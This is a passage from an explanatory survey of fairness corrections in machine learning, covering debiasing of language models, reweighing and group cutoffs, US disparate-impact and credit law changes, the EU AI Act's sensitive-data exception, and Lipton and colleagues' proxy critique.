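When the correlation is high, the same occupations remain the most biased, but the amount of bias can still fall. In the largest model, prompting cut the average bias from 22 to 10 percentage points while the correlation stayed at 0.94. For Llama 3 8B, a prompt that first replaced gendered terms with neutral placeholders reduced bias from about 28 to 6 points and the correlation to 0.69, but the same prompt left correlations of 0.93 or more in two of the other models. Because no prompt worked reliably everywhere, Sivakumar and colleagues recommend making the pre-trained model fairer.

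Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested that advice on Adult, ACS employment and German Credit, with each record rewritten as text. Before giving the models any of these tasks, the researchers trained them further to assign similar probabilities to "women" and "men" as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the average difference between the two probabilities from 56 to 6 points, compared with 51 after ordinary preference training. Because the method changes the training objective rather than the corpus, the study tests whether an early correction survives, but not whether cleaning data is the best way to make one.

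After fine-tuning, the corrected models were fairer in 23 of 27 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions were on German Credit, which doesn't record sex reliably. But the gains were small. On Adult, the demographic parity gap was more than 30 points in all three models, and the correction reduced it by about 1 point or less. Adding swapped copies to the task data reduced Phi-3's gap more, from 34.2 to 30.9 points, but didn't help the other two models.

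The best results came from combining both corrections when the language model stayed frozen and only a simple classifier learned from its output. These are the demographic parity gaps for the ACS employment task, in percentage points:

| | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.4 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Language model corrected first | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Swapped copies added to task data | 8.0 | 6.1 | 7.3 |
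| Both | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points with both corrections. When Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned the language models themselves on the same task, combining the corrections worked no better than correcting the language model alone. An early correction may therefore help most when developers leave the pre-trained model unchanged, although on the Adult dataset the gaps narrowed by less than 2 points even with frozen models.

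## Whether the group may be known when decisions are made

Almost every correction uses group membership at some point. Group cutoffs need it for each new applicant, but massaging, reweighing and resampling need it only while someone prepares the training data. An employer could compute the weights from old personnel files, train a model, and never ask an applicant's race or sex.

The best practical argument for pre-processing is that the finished classifier does not need to know a person's group. This holds even if separate cutoffs for each group are more accurate. Kamiran and Calders assumed from the start that the classifier should not use the sensitive attribute A. They cite a case in which the law required this even though it reduced accuracy. In March 2011, the European Court of Justice ruled that from 21 December 2012 insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although male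 drivers have more accidents.

The argument doesn't cover every pre-processing method. Rank repair, LFR, the correlation remover and Sohn and colleagues' editing network all need a new person's group to transform that person's record. In-processing can also have the same advantage, since Agarwal and colleagues' reduction can use the group during training without needing it when decisions are made.

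### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. An employer commits disparate treatment by intentionally deciding on the basis of race or sex, or by deliberately using a stand-in for them. Disparate impact, which requires no intent, occurs when a rule that doesn't mention any group disproportionately harms one and the employer can't justify the rule. The Supreme Court first accepted this theory in Griggs v. Duke Power in 1971, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig recounts in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. In 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

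Avoiding disparate impact can conflict with avoiding disparate treatment. A model trained in the ordinary way may have an unlawful impact, but a separate cutoff for each race treats people differently because of race. Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cutoffs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Using A only in training appears to avoid both problems.

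Scholars disagree about whether training a model with group information counts as disparate treatment. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, acknowledge an argument that it does not, citing the legal scholar Pauline Kim. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam after seeing that white firefighters did better on it. According to the argument, training a model with group information is more like designing a fair test before anyone takes it.

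However, if the features fully reveal group membership, a model without A can still reproduce any pair of group cutoffs. Lipton and colleagues therefore think such a model should be no less legally suspect than one that uses A openly. They add that the legality of using A openly is also debated, because treating groups differently in the technical sense may not be disparate treatment in the legal sense.

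### Federal policy since April 2025

Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 April, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Its stated reason is that such liability all but requires businesses to take race into account. The order told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review pending cases, including those on credit and housing. It also told the Attorney General to look for grounds to act against similar state laws. But a president can't repeal a statute by executive order, so disparate-impact liability remains in Title VII and private plaintiffs can still sue.

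The rules on credit changed a year later. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination by lenders, and since 1977 its implementing rules, Regulation B, had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and due to take effect 90 days later, removed the test. The bureau reasons that ECOA has no wording about the effects of a lender's actions, whereas Title VII bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee's status. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report stating that courts were free to look at effects and to use Griggs as a guide. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations argue in their complaint of 27 May 2026, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), that the rule contradicts fifty years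 of consistent interpretation.

The ban on disparate treatment remains, and it affects the choice of method. Age is the only protected characteristic that a credit scoring system may use as a variable, so a lender that set cutoffs by race or sex would take a serious legal risk. A lender also may not use neutral criteria as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by group. The CFPB did not discuss training weights, but a lender that reweighs its records to approve more women might fall under that wording, though it could reply that it was only correcting an error in the labels.

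Under this rule, a lender has less legal reason to correct a disparity and still runs some risk in doing so. Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. Some states also have disparate-impact laws.

### When European developers may use sensitive data

Checking a model for ethnic bias usually requires data on ethnicity, which European data protection law restricts. Ethnicity belongs to the "special categories" of personal data, along with health, political opinions and several others. Sex and age do not, so developers can use them under the ordinary rules. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose scope van Bekkum (2024) analyses in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, created an exception for companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. They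 could use special categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
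- The developer deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer records why it needed them.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved the exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, with the same conditions. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI systems and models. These added groups can rely on it only if the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. The extension permits them to look for bias but doesn't require them to.

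According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked in January that such use still be allowed only where strictly necessary, and the final text keeps that limit. The amendments are in force, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they delay the obligations for many high-risk systems until 2027 or 2028.

The conditions suit reweighing well. A developer can use ethnicity to compute the weights, train the model, and then delete the ethnicity data. Group cutoffs would require the operator to collect every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system runs, and Article 4a does not settle whether that still counts as correcting bias. The ban on sharing the data, however, makes it harder for a separate organisation to do the pre-processing. Article 4a governs only the use of data, so it doesn't make different treatment lawful under discrimination law, which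 was the issue in the insurance case.

### Hair length as a stand-in for sex

Lipton and colleagues argue that using the group only in training has drawbacks that its supporters overlook. They simulated 2,000 job applicants, half of them women, and used 70 per cent for training and the rest for testing. Men had 11 years of work experience on average and women 5. Women also had longer hair, but past hiring depended only on experience. Under the simulation's formula, an applicant with 9 years of experience had about a 5 per cent chance of having been hired, and one with 12 years had a 99 per cent chance.

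An in-processing method that used sex during training but not afterwards nearly equalised hiring, with women's rate at 105 per cent of men's. It did this by favouring long hair. The model rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience, whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job. Reweighing without A can have the same effect, because each person's cutoff then depends on which group their record resembles.

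Group cutoffs keep the members of each group in order of their scores. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with the best possible scores, they are also at least as accurate as any rule without A that accepts the same share of each group. Such a rule can differ from the cutoffs only by passing over some people and accepting less promising members of the same group instead. The accuracy it loses is

2 × share of applicants passed over × (their average probability of a positive label − the average for those accepted instead)

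If a rule rejects 5 per cent of applicants, whose average probability is 80 per cent, and accepts an equal number of others, who average 40 per cent, its accuracy falls by 4 percentage points.

A test on real university admissions data showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The data covered about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women were admitted at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues added bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. In the test half of the data, the training-only method turned 43 admissions into rejections, and 5 of those 43 applicants were women whose records resembled men's.

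Without correction, women's predicted admission rate was 71.4 per cent of men's. The training-only method raised this to 77.6 per cent, the most it could achieve. Separate cutoffs for each group raised it to 78.3 per cent at the same accuracy, and to about 100 per cent if accuracy fell by up to one point more. Five public datasets mostly showed larger differences. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of everyone else's.

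| Prediction task and protected group | No correction | Training-only method | Group cutoffs at the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Response to marketing, married people | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default, women | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employees leaving, married people | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customers leaving, married people | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

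Lipton and colleagues also warn that developers who can't use A have a perverse incentive to add features that predict only group membership, because doing so could improve the results. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) repeats the hair-length criticism and warns that such methods risk amplifying the injustice they are meant to correct.

### Replies to the hair-length objection

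A developer who may not use group cutoffs can either apply a correction only in training or make none. Compared with no correction, raising women's relative admission rate from 71.4 to 77.6 per cent is a gain, even if cutoffs could have done better. But the applicants rejected because of the correction include women who would otherwise have been admitted, and the developer may not know who they are.

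The method would still fail without hair length, which Lipton and colleagues concede no sensible employer would give a model. With only experience left, the model would have to apply the same standard to both sexes, and women would still be hired less often unless it accepted or rejected everybody. The correction works through features that reveal the group. Most real proxies also carry useful information, so the distortion is harder to spot than in the example.

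The experiments probably exaggerate the difference in performance. They tested only one in-processing method, which relies on an approximation and cut accuracy from 82 to 74 per cent on the credit data. Other training-only methods might come closer to the performance of group cutoffs. The theorem applies to all of them, but it assumes that the decision-maker knows the true probabilities. Lipton and colleagues accept that imbalanced or unrepresentative datasets can make the advantage of group cutoffs hard to achieve in practice.

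The case against training-only methods is strongest where the law allows decisions to take group membership into account. A hospital that may lawfully use sex in deciding whom to screen has little reason to make a model infer it from other features. An American employer may not be able to openly set different cutoffs for women and men, so for that employer the objection is a reason to check which women and men a corrected model rejects.

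### When nobody has recorded the group

Some organisations don't have data on people's groups, even in their old records. Regulation B generally bars American lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as when lenders test themselves for discrimination. Without group data, a developer can't compute the weights for reweighing, train an adversary or choose a separate cutoff for each group.

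The usual substitute is to infer the group from other information, such as names and addresses. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may use such "proxy analysis" to check their compliance with ECOA, but the bureau declined to add guidance.

Random errors in the inferred groups make a disparity look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the inference is right for a share q of each, then

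measured gap = (2q − 1) × true gap

If group membership is guessed with 80 per cent accuracy, a true gap of 20 points looks like 12. A lender who knows the accuracy can reverse the calculation to estimate the true gap, but can't fix a correction applied to the wrong people. The table shows the effect for the hiring company with base rates of 60 and 20 per cent, assuming the same 80 per cent accuracy.

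| | No correction | True groups known | Groups inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing: gap in weighted base rates | 40 points | 0 | 28 points |
| Cutoffs of 80 and 40 per cent: gap in true positive rates | 35 points | 0 | 16 points |

The rows measure different gaps, so they don't show which method works better. In both cases, an inference that is right four times out of five leaves much of the disparity in place.

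Real errors are unlikely to be random. A tool that infers race from addresses will tend to misclassify people who live where their group is rare. Their incomes may differ from those of the rest of their group, so the measured gap could be too large or too small.

An organisation could instead ask a sample of people to state their group. This gives better data for measuring disparities if those who answer resemble those who don't. The organisation could also train on the sample alone, though with fewer records. A third option is to give more weight to records the model predicts badly, in the hope that these include neglected groups. This needs no group data, but it also gives more weight to mislabelled records, and it aims to reduce errors rather than equalise acceptance rates.

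### What each stage requires

| Correction | Group needed for training | Group needed for each decision | Access to data | Access to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-processing:** massaging, reweighing, resampling | Yes | No | Training records | None, but someone must train a model on the corrected data |
| **Pre-processing:** adversarial representations, FARE | Yes | No | Training records and each new person's features | None, but the model must accept Z as its input |
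| **Pre-processing:** rank repair, LFR, Sohn and colleagues' method | Yes | Yes | Training records and each new person's features | None, but the model must accept the transformed features |
| **In-processing:** the reduction, fairness penalties | Yes | No, unless A is a feature | Training records | Control over training; the reduction can leave the learner's code unchanged |
| **Post-processing:** group cutoffs | Only to choose the cutoffs | Yes | A sample with scores, labels and groups | Scores only |
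| **Post-processing:** cutoffs based on estimated groups | Only to fit the estimates and choose the cutoffs | No, but features must predict it | A sample with features, scores, labels and groups, then each new person's features | Scores only |
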